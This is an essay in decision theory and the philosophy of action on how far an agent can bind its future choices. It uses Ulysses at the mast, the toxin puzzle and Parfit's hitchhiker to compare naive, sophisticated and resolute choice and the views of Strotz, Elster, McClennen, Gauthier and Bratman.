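# Partial and Total Commitment: How Much of Its Own Future an Agent Can Bind

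## What it means to bind a future choice

In decision theory and the philosophy of action, an agent commits when it settles now what it will do later. Some commitments rely on outside means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who wants to save for retirement but spends the money whenever there is a chance to save it, and so joins a scheme that deducts contributions automatically and requires a month's notice to leave. Other commitments consist only of making up one's mind. Both kinds are hard to reconcile with the standard theory of rational choice, under which an agent should take the option it most prefers at the moment of choosing. An earlier decision seems unnecessary if it agrees with that preference, and seems to lead to a mistake if it doesn't.

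One plausible view is that an agent can coherently bind some of its future choices but not all of them. Assessing this view requires definite meanings for "bind" and "all". The example of a short walk home introduces most of the terms needed.

### One walk home, three choosers

Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, describes a man leaving his office who wants dinner at home and a good night's sleep. His road passes a bar, and he knows that his friends there will call him over and that by then he will prefer the beer. He could also go home another way. Verbeek distinguishes this case from weakness of will because the man's preference changes while he remains rational.

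```
Leaving the office
 |
 |-- back streets --> home, after a longer walk
 |
 |-- usual road ----> outside the bar
                       |
                       |-- walk on --> home, in time for dinner
                       |
                       |-- go in ----> evening at the bar
```

Some invented numbers make the options easy to compare.

| Outcome | Value to him at the office | Value to him outside the bar |
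|---|---|---|
| Home by the usual road | 10 | 5 |
| Home by the back streets | 8 | (he is not there) |
| Evening at the bar | 2 | 9 |

Reversals like this one are common. According to the *Dynamic Choice* entry, experiments suggest that people and other animals value a reward steeply more as it gets closer, so they can come to prefer a small reward available soon to a larger one available later.

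A naive chooser plans without considering that he may change his mind later. He sees three routes through the tree, likes "usual road, then walk on" best, and sets off expecting an outcome worth 10. When he reaches the bar, he goes in, and ends up with an outcome worth 2 by the values he had at the office.

A sophisticated chooser plans around the change. He starts from the end of the tree and predicts what he will actually do outside the bar. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, calls this backward induction, and notes that the player has to predict her own later moves along with everyone else's. The man predicts that he would go in, which makes the usual road worth 2 to him and the back streets worth 8, so he takes the back streets.

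A resolute chooser takes the usual road, reaches the bar, and walks on because that was the plan. He gets the payoff of 10 that the naive man only hoped for. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) uses the language of games to describe resolute choice as cooperation between present and future selves, and sophisticated choice as what the selves settle for when they cannot cooperate. The paper treats psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem for resolute choice.

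Other writers doubt that resolute choice makes sense in this tree. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory*, object that choosing against one's preferences to keep to a plan "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". If the man cares about keeping his plans, the value he puts on walking on should already reflect that, and then he is doing what he prefers. Verbeek replies in effect that to prefer something is to judge it better, and that a person can judge the beer better and still act on the plan. The dispute will come up again because McClennen and Gauthier built whole theories of rationality on resoluteness.

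The experiment in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* sorted its subjects into the three types. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. This result is awkward for Steele and Stefánsson, who take the sophisticated approach to be the rational one, but it doesn't settle how people ought to choose.

An agent is dynamically consistent when it later does what it earlier planned to do. The man fails this test if he is naive. He passes if he is sophisticated, because he plans only what he expects to carry out, or if he is resolute, because he sticks to his plan. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) uses a stricter test, which requires the plan that looked best beforehand to still look best at every later time. The man's preferences fail this stricter test whether he is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

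### Menus, policies and the boundary

A menu is the set of options left open for a later choice. The man leaves himself a menu of two if he picks the usual road, but only one if he picks the back streets, which amounts to fixing his later act. Jon Elster, as Verbeek reports it, defines commitment roughly as acting now so that the agent's later alternatives are a proper subset of what they would otherwise have been, where the binding is easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing later unaided. The narrower word for this is precommitment, which also covers attaching a penalty to an option without removing it.

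Economists use menus to tell naive from sophisticated choosers. Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, compares the menus people first choose with what they later pick from them. Sophisticated people choose the right commitments, while naive people overlook some that would have benefited them. The naive walker, for example, sees no reason to give up two points for a shorter menu.

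So far, the man learns nothing on the way. Now suppose that on one evening in ten, after he has chosen his route, he gets a message that dinner is cancelled. On those evenings, by the preferences he has at the office, an evening at the bar is worth 12, going home by the usual road is worth 4, and going home by the back streets is worth 2. His later self still wants to go into the bar whether or not he gets a message.

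A policy, which game theorists call a "strategy", is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. The man has three points of choice: at the office, outside the bar with no message, and outside the bar with one. Each offers two options, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. The game theory textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) gives the general rule of multiplying the numbers of options at all the points where the agent might have to choose. The count includes policies with clauses that should never apply, such as "take the back streets, but if I am ever outside the bar, walk on". Osborne suggests reading such clauses as instructions in case of a mistake. Without them, only five distinct plans remain, one for the back streets and four for the usual road.

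Partial commitment means fixing the act, or narrowing the options, in some future situations and leaving the rest to later choice. The man might resolve, "With no message I walk on; if there is one, I'll decide at the door." A commitment's boundary separates the situations it covers from those it leaves open, here the evenings without a message from the evenings with one. He could also leave his bank card at the office and carry only enough cash for one beer, which would rule out a long evening without fixing what he does. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004) similarly treats contracts as lists of outcomes. The parties bind themselves not to consider anything off the list and leave open which item they will choose.

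Total commitment fixes what the agent does in every future situation and whether the commitment itself may change.

### Three things "binding everything" can mean

People who talk of binding everything do not always mean total commitment in that full sense. The weakest thing they can mean is one fixed act, performed whatever the agent learns. Engineers call this open-loop control. Russo (2023), in *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization*, contrasts it with closed-loop control, in which the decision-maker picks a policy and each act responds to what has happened by then. The gap between the best policy and the best fixed sequence of acts often goes by the name "value of information". For the man going home, it comes out like this:

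| What he does | Average value, judged at the office |
|---|---|
| Usual road, choosing afresh outside the bar | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.0 |
| Back streets every evening | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 |
| Usual road, walking on whatever he learns | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Usual road, walking on unless dinner is off | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2 |

The value of information is 0.8, the difference between the last two rows. If the agent carries out a complete policy, it can never do worse than a fixed act, judged by the values the agent held when choosing it, because a policy can assign the same act everywhere. Steele and Stefánsson cite a related theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967: an agent who maximises expected utility will always look at free evidence before deciding. But the theorem concerns an agent who learns something, and the man also changes what he wants. He averages 3.0 if he stays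 free to respond to the news and 7.4 if he binds himself to the back streets whatever the news.

"Binding everything" can also mean adopting a complete policy that responds to what the agent learns. "Walk on unless dinner is off" is part of such a policy, which settles every choice in the tree. But the policy may still be only an intention, which the man can reconsider on any evening. *Sequential Games* distinguishes commitment from intention by asking the reader to imagine that each player instructs a trustworthy agent, or programs a machine, "rather than just planning it in his mind".

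If those instructions also say "and take no further orders from me", they become the strongest of the three, a standing rule whose maker gives up the power to revise it. Contract theorists treat giving up that power as a separate assumption. In a model from *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information*, a firm and an insurer sign a contract whose payments depend on how many people the firm later employs. Their ability to bind themselves not to renegotiate is stated as an additional assumption.

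Whether an agent can revise its plan can matter a great deal, even when the plan itself is the same. In one of Osborne's examples, a challenger decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent, if challenged, decides whether to fight. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters and the incumbent doesn't fight, the challenger gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1. If they fight, both get 0. An incumbent that merely plans to fight will give in once challenged, because 1 is better than 0. The challenger can work this out, so it enters. An incumbent that could not change its plan to fight would keep the challenger out and get 2.

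The idea of an agent binding all its future choices is not contradictory. Osborne opens his chapter by observing that the ordinary model of a strategic game has each player choose a plan "once and for all", with no chance to modify it as events unfold. A critic might object that such models leave out the option of abandoning the plan, but that option can be added to the game tree. The larger tree has complete policies of its own, some of which keep the plan at every opportunity to abandon it. As long as someone can write down the full tree, a policy can cover it. So the claim that an agent cannot bind all its choices needs a further premise about agents or their powers, for instance that no one can list the situations in advance, or that no one can give up the power to revise.

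### Four ways total commitment might fail

Different premises would give different kinds of failure, and discussions of commitment easily run them together.

Total commitment might be self-contradictory. Suppose a man declares that each evening's decision binds him on every later evening. If he decides one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, both decisions bind him on Wednesday, and no amount of willpower would let him follow both.

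A plan for every situation might also be consistent but impossible to carry out. Russo's example is a robot with 50 sensor readings, each rounded to one of ten values. It has 10<sup>50</sup> possible states, and a table with an entry for each is too large to store, let alone compute. Steele and Stefánsson discuss decision-makers who are unaware of some of the possibilities that bear on their choice. Conceiving of a new possibility, which is called awareness growth, differs from learning which of the known possibilities is true. The man can write a clause for a cancelled dinner because he has thought of one. For everything else he can write "in any other case, walk on", which covers the unforeseen but has him walk on even if the bar is on fire, just as he would on an ordinary night.

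If a total commitment settles every later act, the person may just be executing instructions like a machine, and no longer be an agent. That depends partly on what a decision does to the other options. Scott Shapiro, as Verbeek presents him, holds that a genuine decision removes them, so a man who has decided to go home instead of to a bar can do nothing else. Verbeek objects that deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will, and nobody could blame a man for breaking a genuine decision. On Verbeek's own view, the man can still go into the bar but ought not to. If he had settled every evening of his life in advance, then on Shapiro's view he would have nothing left to choose, while on Verbeek's he could still break any of those decisions.

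Finally, total commitment might be possible but worse than the alternative. Walking on whatever the news leaves the man 0.8 worse off than the best policy would. Whether a commitment fails in this way depends on what it is compared with. If he takes the back streets, he ignores the news just as completely, but he ends up 4.4 better off than if he were free to choose afresh.

The same two questions apply to each of the eight cases that follow, from Ulysses and his mast to two drivers who race to commit first. In which of the three senses does anyone try to bind everything, and which of the four failures results, if any? If the failures are contradictions, the claim that an agent cannot bind all its future choices is true as it stands. If they are mostly disadvantages, an agent can bind all its choices, and the interesting question is when it should.

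## Ulysses at the mast

Verbeek calls the man on his way home Ulysses and the bar the Sirens, after the standard example in writing on commitment. In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, the sorceress Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) about the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of men. She advises him to stop his crew's ears with wax and row past. If he wants to listen himself, the crew should tie him hand and foot to the mast and add more rope if he begs them to let him go.

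Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, who offer knowledge as well as music. Circe's advice lets him experience their power "without penalty", as the Dickinson College Commentaries put it. When he hears the song, he signals with his eyebrows for the crew to free him, but two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and tie him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take the wax from their ears and untie him.

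### What the ropes cover

The ropes bind very little: one man's movements, for one stretch of sea.

| | In earshot of the Sirens | Past the island |
|---|---|---|
| Ulysses' movements | Fixed at the mast | Open |
| His requests to go free | The crew answer with more rope | No longer needed |
| The crew's movements | Open: they row, steer and tighten knots | Open |
| The crew's hearing | Blocked by wax | Restored |
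| The ship's course | In the crew's hands | Ulysses decides |

Circe describes two routes beyond the Sirens but deliberately leaves the choice to Ulysses. Soon after the crew untie him, they see smoke and heavy surf and drop their oars in terror, and the ship stops. Ulysses walks among the men, gets them rowing again, and orders the steersman to hug the cliff. Leaving this part of the voyage open also allows him to choose badly. Circe had told him not to arm himself against Scylla, a six-headed monster living in that cliff, but he puts on his armour anyway, and Scylla takes six of his men.

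### Who unties him

In Homer's account, neither Circe, in her advice, nor Ulysses, in his order to the crew, says when to untie him. They say only that the crew should add more rope if he asks to be released. A crew that followed this to the letter would never have let him go, but his crew untied him because they understood what the ropes were for.

A binding's release condition is the circumstance that ends it. For Ulysses, the condition is that the ship has passed out of earshot. This works because it doesn't depend on his asking and the crew can check it without his help. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can't tell from his behaviour, because a nod that means "it's over" looks just like a nod that means "let me go to them". He will be the first to know when the singing stops, since the crew have wax in their ears and can't hear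 it. Homer doesn't explain how they judged the moment, but rowers face backwards, so they could watch the island recede.

Ulysses couldn't have managed this alone. He would have undone any knot he could when the singing started, and a knot he couldn't undo would have left him stuck at the mast. In principle, a rope that gives way after an hour could replace the crew. But the wind dropped as the ship neared the island, and the men had to furl the sail and row, so a rope timed for sailing speed might have freed him right in front of the meadow. The crew were not bound, so they could adjust to the calm.

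### Elster's definition

The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster named a 1979 book after the story. Verbeek takes Elster's definition of commitment from that book. It requires the agent's later options to be a proper subset of what they would otherwise have been, meaning that at least one option is removed and none is added. Suppose that Ulysses, if unbound within earshot of the Sirens, could stay aboard, swim to the meadow or seize the steering oar. The ropes reduce his options from {stay, swim, steer} to {stay}.

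Verbeek sees no reason for Elster's further requirement that binding be the easier course, since a knot that is hard to tie removes options just as well as a simple one. He also thinks the subset condition is too strict. If the man on his way home attends an evening lecture to avoid the bar, he loses one option and gains several others, yet he seems to have committed himself.

The mast raises a further difficulty, because the effect of the ropes on Ulysses's options changes over time. While he can hear the Sirens, he has fewer options than he would have had without the ropes. An hour later he has far more, because without them he would be dying in a meadow. So the definition has to apply to one stretch of time. But while he is in earshot, it fits him equally well whether the crew plan to untie him afterwards or leave him there for life, so the release condition has to come from outside the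 definition.

### Strotz on changing tastes

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, brought the problem into economics, with Ulysses' request for ropes as the epigraph. The paper asks whether a person who plans his spending, and stays free to reconsider, will keep to the plan even if everything turns out as he expected. At date τ, he values a path of consumption C(t) at

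∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

where u is the satisfaction he gets at date t and λ is the weight he gives to satisfaction at that distance from the present. Strotz separates distance from date. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is close or because it is his birthday. His birthday stays where it is, but the distance to it shrinks every day, so the weights shift even though nothing else has changed.

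Strotz proves that a plan survives this shift in general only if λ(t) = k<sup>t</sup>, which means each extra year of waiting reduces the weight by the same factor. Some invented numbers show why. In 1956, a man is choosing between a reward worth 10 in 1957 and one worth 15 in 1958.

| Weights for now, next year, the year after | Judged in 1956 | Judged in 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 5 against 3.75: take the 10 | 10 against 7.5: take the 10 |
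| 1, 0.5, 0.4 | 5 against 6: wait for the 15 | 10 against 7.5: take the 10 |

In the second row the man changes his mind, although he has learned nothing new. Strotz describes him as "a different person with a new discount function".

If he sees this coming, he has two remedies. One is precommitment, as when Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so. The other is consistent planning, in which he rejects any plan that he won't follow and picks the best of the rest. A sophisticated chooser uses one or the other. Ulysses could plan consistently by staying out of earshot of the Sirens, or precommit by having himself tied to the mast.

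In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) draws Ulysses's choices as decision trees and adds a long detour that Homer's Circe never mentions. The outcomes are as follows.

| Plan | Hears the song? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sail close with no precautions | Yes | Dies on the island |
| Take the long way round | No | Home late |
| Sail close with wax in every ear | No | Home early |
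| Sail close, with the crew in wax and Ulysses in ropes | Yes | Home early |

Ulysses does much better by being tied to the mast, so it is puzzling that people don't bind themselves more often. Strotz attributes this to uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes them willing to give something up to keep their options open. Under certainty, he thinks, a person whose tastes shift in this way would always prefer to precommit. This also suggests why Ulysses bound himself for the Sirens but not for the sea beyond. Circe told him exactly what he would want near the Sirens and why he shouldn't have it, but she was less definite about what came after.

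The comparison between Ulysses and Strotz's spender fails in one respect. The Sirens stay on their island, so the ship can leave them behind. The spender gives extra weight to whatever is near in time, and he does so again each day. Because his temptation keeps returning, it is much less clear when anyone should release him from his commitment.

Ulysses could also sail close, unbound, and row on as planned. Andreou suggests in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that if rational people can stick to a resolution against their present preferences, going to the trouble of removing the alternatives may be "a needlessly roundabout route". But Hammond points out that, in the story, no earlier sailor who heard the Sirens had enough willpower to leave. Anyone who relies on resolve has to explain why Ulysses would be the first.

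### Tied for good

Suppose the crew follow the order and never untie him. Ulysses is still at the mast when they see smoke and drop their oars. This is "binding everything" in the weakest sense, since his act is fixed whatever he learns. He hasn't totally committed himself, because he can still shout orders. The crew might ignore his pleas for release but obey an order to hug the cliff. To commit totally, he would have to settle every later order before the ship reached the island and tell the crew to disregard anything he said afterwards.

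Neither arrangement is contradictory, and leaving him tied up takes only a strong rope and an obedient crew. But he had himself tied up so that he could both hear the song and get home, and he can do very little to get home if he can't leave the mast. Later in the same book, Zeus wrecks the ship, and Ulysses lashes the broken mast to the keel and floats away on the two timbers. When the whirlpool Charybdis sucks the timbers under, he survives by hanging from a fig tree until they come back up, which he couldn't have done if he were still tied to the mast.

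If Ulysses would otherwise die on the island, permanent ropes are better than no ropes. They are worse than taking the long way round, and much worse than ropes that come off. Total binding is therefore disadvantageous here, to a degree that depends on what else he could have done, but permanence alone does not make it a mistake. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters that apparent opponents and neutrals had written to his enemy Pompey, and burned them to avoid becoming angry. Burning them was irreversible, but Caesar gave up only the chance to read those letters, while Ulysses, if the crew never untie him, gives up almost everything he might later need to do.

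Whether the crew would have any right to hold him is a separate question. Philosophers call an agreement a "Ulysses contract" when one person asks another to hold her to her present intentions and to ignore her if she later tries to withdraw. Andreou calls such contracts controversial and notes that they come up most often in discussions of mental illness. Strotz had already seen the difficulty in the case of a man who sets up an irrevocable trust and then tries to revoke it. He regarded a person over time as effectively many people, and doubted that the idea of respecting a person's own choices had any meaning in such a case.

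*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that a person's earlier wish has authority over her later one only if it better expresses the values she still holds at the later time. Ulysses plausibly passes this test while he can hear the Sirens. He still cares about his home, and his earlier order expresses that better than his frantic nodding to be untied. Once he is out of earshot, there is no longer any reason to think the earlier order is the better guide to what he values. If so, the crew's authority to hold him ends at about the point where they actually untied him, and keeping him at the mast any longer would wrong him as well as ruin his plans.

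Verbeek gives an example in which the earlier wish shouldn't override the later one. Mark is eleven and thinks that girls are "totally yucky", but he has noticed that slightly older boys change their minds, and he expects to change his too. Unlike Ulysses, he has no reason to distrust his later judgement, since what is good for a boy of eleven may not be good for him at sixteen. Verbeek concludes that Mark should make no decision now. A binding without a release condition would stop an agent from acting on a change of mind like Mark's as well as on the kind the Sirens cause.

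### A captain who bound himself too early

Another reason a total commitment made before Ulysses met Circe would have failed is that he didn't yet know he could be tied to the mast. Hammond reads the episode as a decision tree that grows while Circe talks. In the first tree, a sailor sees only a short route and a long one. Her warning adds the danger, and her advice then adds the wax and finally the ropes.

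Suppose Ulysses had heard rumours of the Sirens earlier and had bound himself and his crew, with no exceptions, to take the long way round. This would have been the best plan he could think of, but it would have prevented him from using the ropes when Circe described them. He would have arrived home late without hearing the song. Andreou similarly argues that people who fail to bind themselves may still have cared about doing so, because a suitable device may be hard to identify. Ulysses, for example, needed Circe to tell him about the ropes.

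### Elster's later doubts

Elster returned to the subject with a more complicated account in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), which lists what people protect themselves against, including passion and changes of preference, and how they do it. They remove options, attach penalties to them, delay them, or avoid learning that they exist. But the same thing can appear on both lists. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, observes that people may precommit themselves against anger, and may also precommit themselves *to* anger to get their way.

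People can bind themselves in the heat of passion as well as when they are calm. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) takes up the traditional assumption that they do so while calm, to forestall later decisions made in passion. Ulysses fits this assumption, since he gave his order before he could hear the Sirens. A man who is furious with his brother does not fit it if he gives away the family house at once because he knows that in a week he will have calmed down and want to share it. Like Ulysses, he removes a later option, but he does it so that he cannot act on his better judgement once he is calm.

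A release condition can help with this. If the gift took effect only after a month, and lapsed unless he confirmed it, his anger would probably pass before it did any permanent harm. Such a delay is useful even when nobody can say in advance which of his two selves will be sensible. But someone else has to set the delay, or he has to set it while calm, because when angry he will choose no delay. A release condition also doesn't undo anything that happens before it applies.

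It does even less to answer Elster's other doubt. His mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had objected that political actors set out to bind other people, never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but it helped to change his mind about constitutions, and he notes that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. In Homer, Ulysses tells the crew about the Sirens beforehand because he thinks it wrong for only one or two to know of the danger. Once past the island, he keeps quiet about Scylla in case the men stop rowing and hide in the hold. He is using their ignorance to limit their options, not his own. A release condition limits how long a binding lasts, but the rowers could object that they never agreed to this one.

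## The toxin and the desert driver: binding by resolution alone

Ulysses had a rope and a crew to tie him up. In two thought experiments, the toxin puzzle and the hitchhiker in the desert, a person has no such help. They gain a great deal by committing now to a later act that will look pointless when the time comes, and they can commit to it only by deciding to do it.

### Two offers

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows a woman a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner checks for the intention. If she has the intention, the money reaches her account by 10 a.m., hours before she is due to drink, and she is then free to change her mind.

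Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but the billionaire is paying for the intention alone. The agent can't plan to form the intention to drink and drop it after midnight, because anyone with that plan does not intend to drink. Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests an equivalent of Ulysses' ropes, such as arranging that, if she fails to drink, a contract gives all her money to a political party she dislikes or a hitman kills her. Her daughter, a lawyer, points out that the billionaire's terms forbid such incentives, as well as hiring a hypnotist or making herself forget the facts.

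The hitchhiker case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in a desert, and he stops the only other driver. He promises her a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. His blush or tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he doesn't believe his own promise. The driver can tell, and she leaves him there.

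Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* adds figures: the payment is $1,000, and the man values his life at $1,000,000. The driver doesn't have to read faces perfectly. On these figures, it is worth being a person who pays if that raises the chance of rescue by more than about one in a thousand. If the woman with the vial would give $10,000 to avoid a day's illness (an invented figure), the two cases line up:

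| | Toxin | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on the act, then does it | $990,000 | $999,000 |
| Settles on the act, then changes course | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Never settles on it | $0 | $0 |

The middle row is the best outcome, but nobody can choose it as a plan. The dispute is about whether a rational person can get the top row or has to accept the bottom one. Neither person's tastes change, unlike those of the man passing the bar. At midnight the woman prefers money without illness, and she still does the next afternoon.

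### Judging the act when it is done

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning in numbered steps. In short:

1. By tomorrow afternoon the woman either has the money or doesn't, and drinking cannot change that.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
3. She knows this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do what they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
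5. So she cannot form the intention, and she doesn't get the money.

This is the orthodox view, on which an act has to be justified at the time of acting. Kavka defends step 4, the surprising one, by comparing intentions with beliefs. People's evidence limits what they can believe, however useful another belief would be, and their reasons for acting limit what they can intend in the same way. If an intention were only an order that people give themselves, the woman would just have to wait until midnight and give the order.

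The same reasoning leaves the man in the desert. Parfit says the man can't decide to keep his promise, even though that decision would save his life, because he knows he will not keep it. According to Arbital, an agent who follows causal decision theory, which judges each act by what it causes, dies there.

Parfit does not think this refutes the orthodox view. The view implies that the man should make himself trustworthy if he can and if that would be better for him. He would then pay, and paying would still be irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and illustrates it with an armed robber who threatens to kill a father's children unless the father opens his safe. The father takes a drug that makes him crazy for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though it makes him act irrationally. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that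 if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, acting on it can't be irrational.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice gives up separability, his name for an assumption behind the orthodox view. As Verbeek explains in *Justifying Rational Choice*, separability requires that the rest of a plan be acceptable at any point only if it would be acceptable as a new plan starting there. Under this assumption, a man at his front door with the driver waiting is in the same position as a man whom a stranger has just asked for $1,000. A resolute chooser denies this, because the first man is finishing a plan he began in the desert.

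McClennen's reason for giving up such a natural assumption is the value of planning to the person at both times. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives an everyday example. Someone taking a coffee break could watch one episode of a television series, but knows that watching it will make them want another.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking before the break | One episode | None | Two episodes |
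| Ranking after the first episode | Two episodes | One episode | None |

As with the three walkers at the bar, a naive viewer ends up watching two episodes, a sophisticated viewer none and a resolute viewer one. The viewer ranks one episode above none both before the break and after the first episode, so the resolute plan beats the sophisticated one by the standards of both the earlier and the later self. Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, describes this appeal to both selves as the core of McClennen's proposal. Planning also saves resources that both selves value, such as those spent on precommitment and on fighting oneself.

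The toxin and desert cases pass the same test. The woman would rather have $990,000 than nothing, both at midnight and when the vial is in front of her. The man prefers $999,000 to a night in the desert, both before the drive and after it. On McClennen's view, she therefore drinks the toxin and he pays the driver.

But McClennen's defence doesn't cover every plan. Suppose the first episode ends on such a cliffhanger that the later self would rather have watched none than stop after one. The resolution would then leave the later self worse off, and that self would have no reason of its own to keep it.

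### Gauthier's test

David Gauthier reaches a similar position by asking what a rational person can sincerely tell someone else. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) proposes a test for when someone has to act on an earlier assurance. The agent compares how well her life will go if she keeps her word with how well it would have gone if she had given no assurance. If keeping it is at least as good, she keeps it, even when breaking it would now be better. Otherwise she does whatever is best from then on.

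The baseline is having made no commitment, rather than having made the best one. Suppose Gauthier offers $100 for an object whose owner would have taken $50. He could have offered less, but if the object is worth $100 to him, he is no worse off than if he had made no offer, so he pays. Suppose instead that he promises to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Keeping the promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he may break it. Gauthier leaves aside what morality adds in either case.

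By this test the woman compares $990,000 with nothing and drinks, and the man compares $999,000 with nothing and pays. For those who find this mad, Gauthier offers a version of Ulysses' mast in which the woman could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, Gauthier argues, it would surely be worth a bad night, so it must be better still to make up her mind and sleep in her own bed. But the couch doesn't quite prove his point, because someone strapped to it makes no choice in the morning, and the orthodox objection is to the choice she would make if she were free.

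Gauthier's test has an awkward consequence when luck is involved. Two farmers could help each other with their harvests. The first farmer's crop ripens first, so he gets help first and has to return it later. If each harvests alone, he gets 5 and his neighbour gets 9. If they help each other, the neighbour gets 10, while the first farmer gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. He expects

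0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

from the exchange, which is better than 5, so he would like to give an assurance. But if he turns out to be unlucky, helping would leave him with 0 instead of 5, and under the test he would not help. The most he can sincerely say is that he will help unless he is unlucky. Given that assurance, the neighbour expects

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8,

which is less than 9, so she refuses. They harvest alone, and both expect to do worse than they could have.

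Threats do even worse. A threat in Gauthier's sense is a sincere intention to do something against one's own interests if the other person doesn't give way. If it fails, carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off than if she had never made it. Under the test she wouldn't carry it out, so she can't sincerely make it.

As a partial remedy, Gauthier applies the test to policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy, so it retaliates. The remedy does not cover what he calls "apocalyptic" threats, whose failure would do more harm than the whole policy could ever do good.

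This was a retreat from a simpler rule that Gauthier defended in the 1980s and used to justify nuclear deterrence. The rule was to carry out a plan if it was rational to adopt it, given what one knew then. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, shows with an example what such a view can require. Two people live on a desert island, and one regularly threatens to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The other's best defence is to become someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to set off the bomb unless given a coconut, and means it. Gauthier once accepted that refusing would be rational, even knowing that both would die, but he later revised his view.

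Gauthier also changed his mind about temptation. *Assure and Threaten* is mainly about dealings between people, but its test applies easily to temptation too. After the first episode, the viewer asks how things would have gone without the resolution. Without it, the viewer would have watched no television at all, which now ranks last, so the viewer should keep the resolution and stop. According to *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Gauthier argued for this extension in 1996 and doubted it in 1997, on the ground that people don't relate to their past selves as they do to other people.

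### Regret, and questions left closed

Michael Bratman also thinks that plans can outweigh present preferences, but he starts from the way people settle on partial plans and fill them in later. He sets out this view in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009), an essay that dates from the 1990s. The Dynamic Choice entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two requirements in his account. The first is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. The second, the no-regret condition, is that a planner should take seriously how she will see matters when the plan is complete, or at suitable stages along the way if it is open-ended. Other things equal, she should avoid changing a plan in ways she will later regret.

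A viewer who gives in to a second episode will regret it when the break is over, so Bratman's planner resists. But the woman who pours the toxin away will have nothing to regret the next day, because she will be healthy and a millionaire. If she drinks it, she will spend the day wishing she hadn't. Bratman therefore disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin. The man in the desert is in the same position, since he won't regret keeping his $1,000 unless he cares about the promise itself. If the woman and the man can foresee this, she can't form the intention to drink and he stays in the desert.

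Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer shows why the no-regret condition is useful. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers one more step, but the highest settings are excruciating. On Bratman's view he should pick a stopping point in advance and keep to it, because if a mere preference for one more step is enough to change the plan this week, it will be enough next week too. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that he doesn't need a stopping point and only needs to stop in good time. Their version constrains the series of choices as a whole but leaves each week's choice open.

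Richard Holton shifts the question from how an agent acts to whether the agent reconsiders. For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed to hold out against inclinations the agent expects to have later, and the rational way to keep it is usually not to reconsider it. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, build on his work and treat resolve as a rational capacity separate from judging well and from deciding in line with one's judgement. Their example is a diner who agonises over the menu and finally orders salmon. Each dish carried past to another table makes the diner doubt the choice. Changing the order would cause fuss, and even thinking about it makes the salmon less enjoyable, so the diner does best to treat the question as closed.

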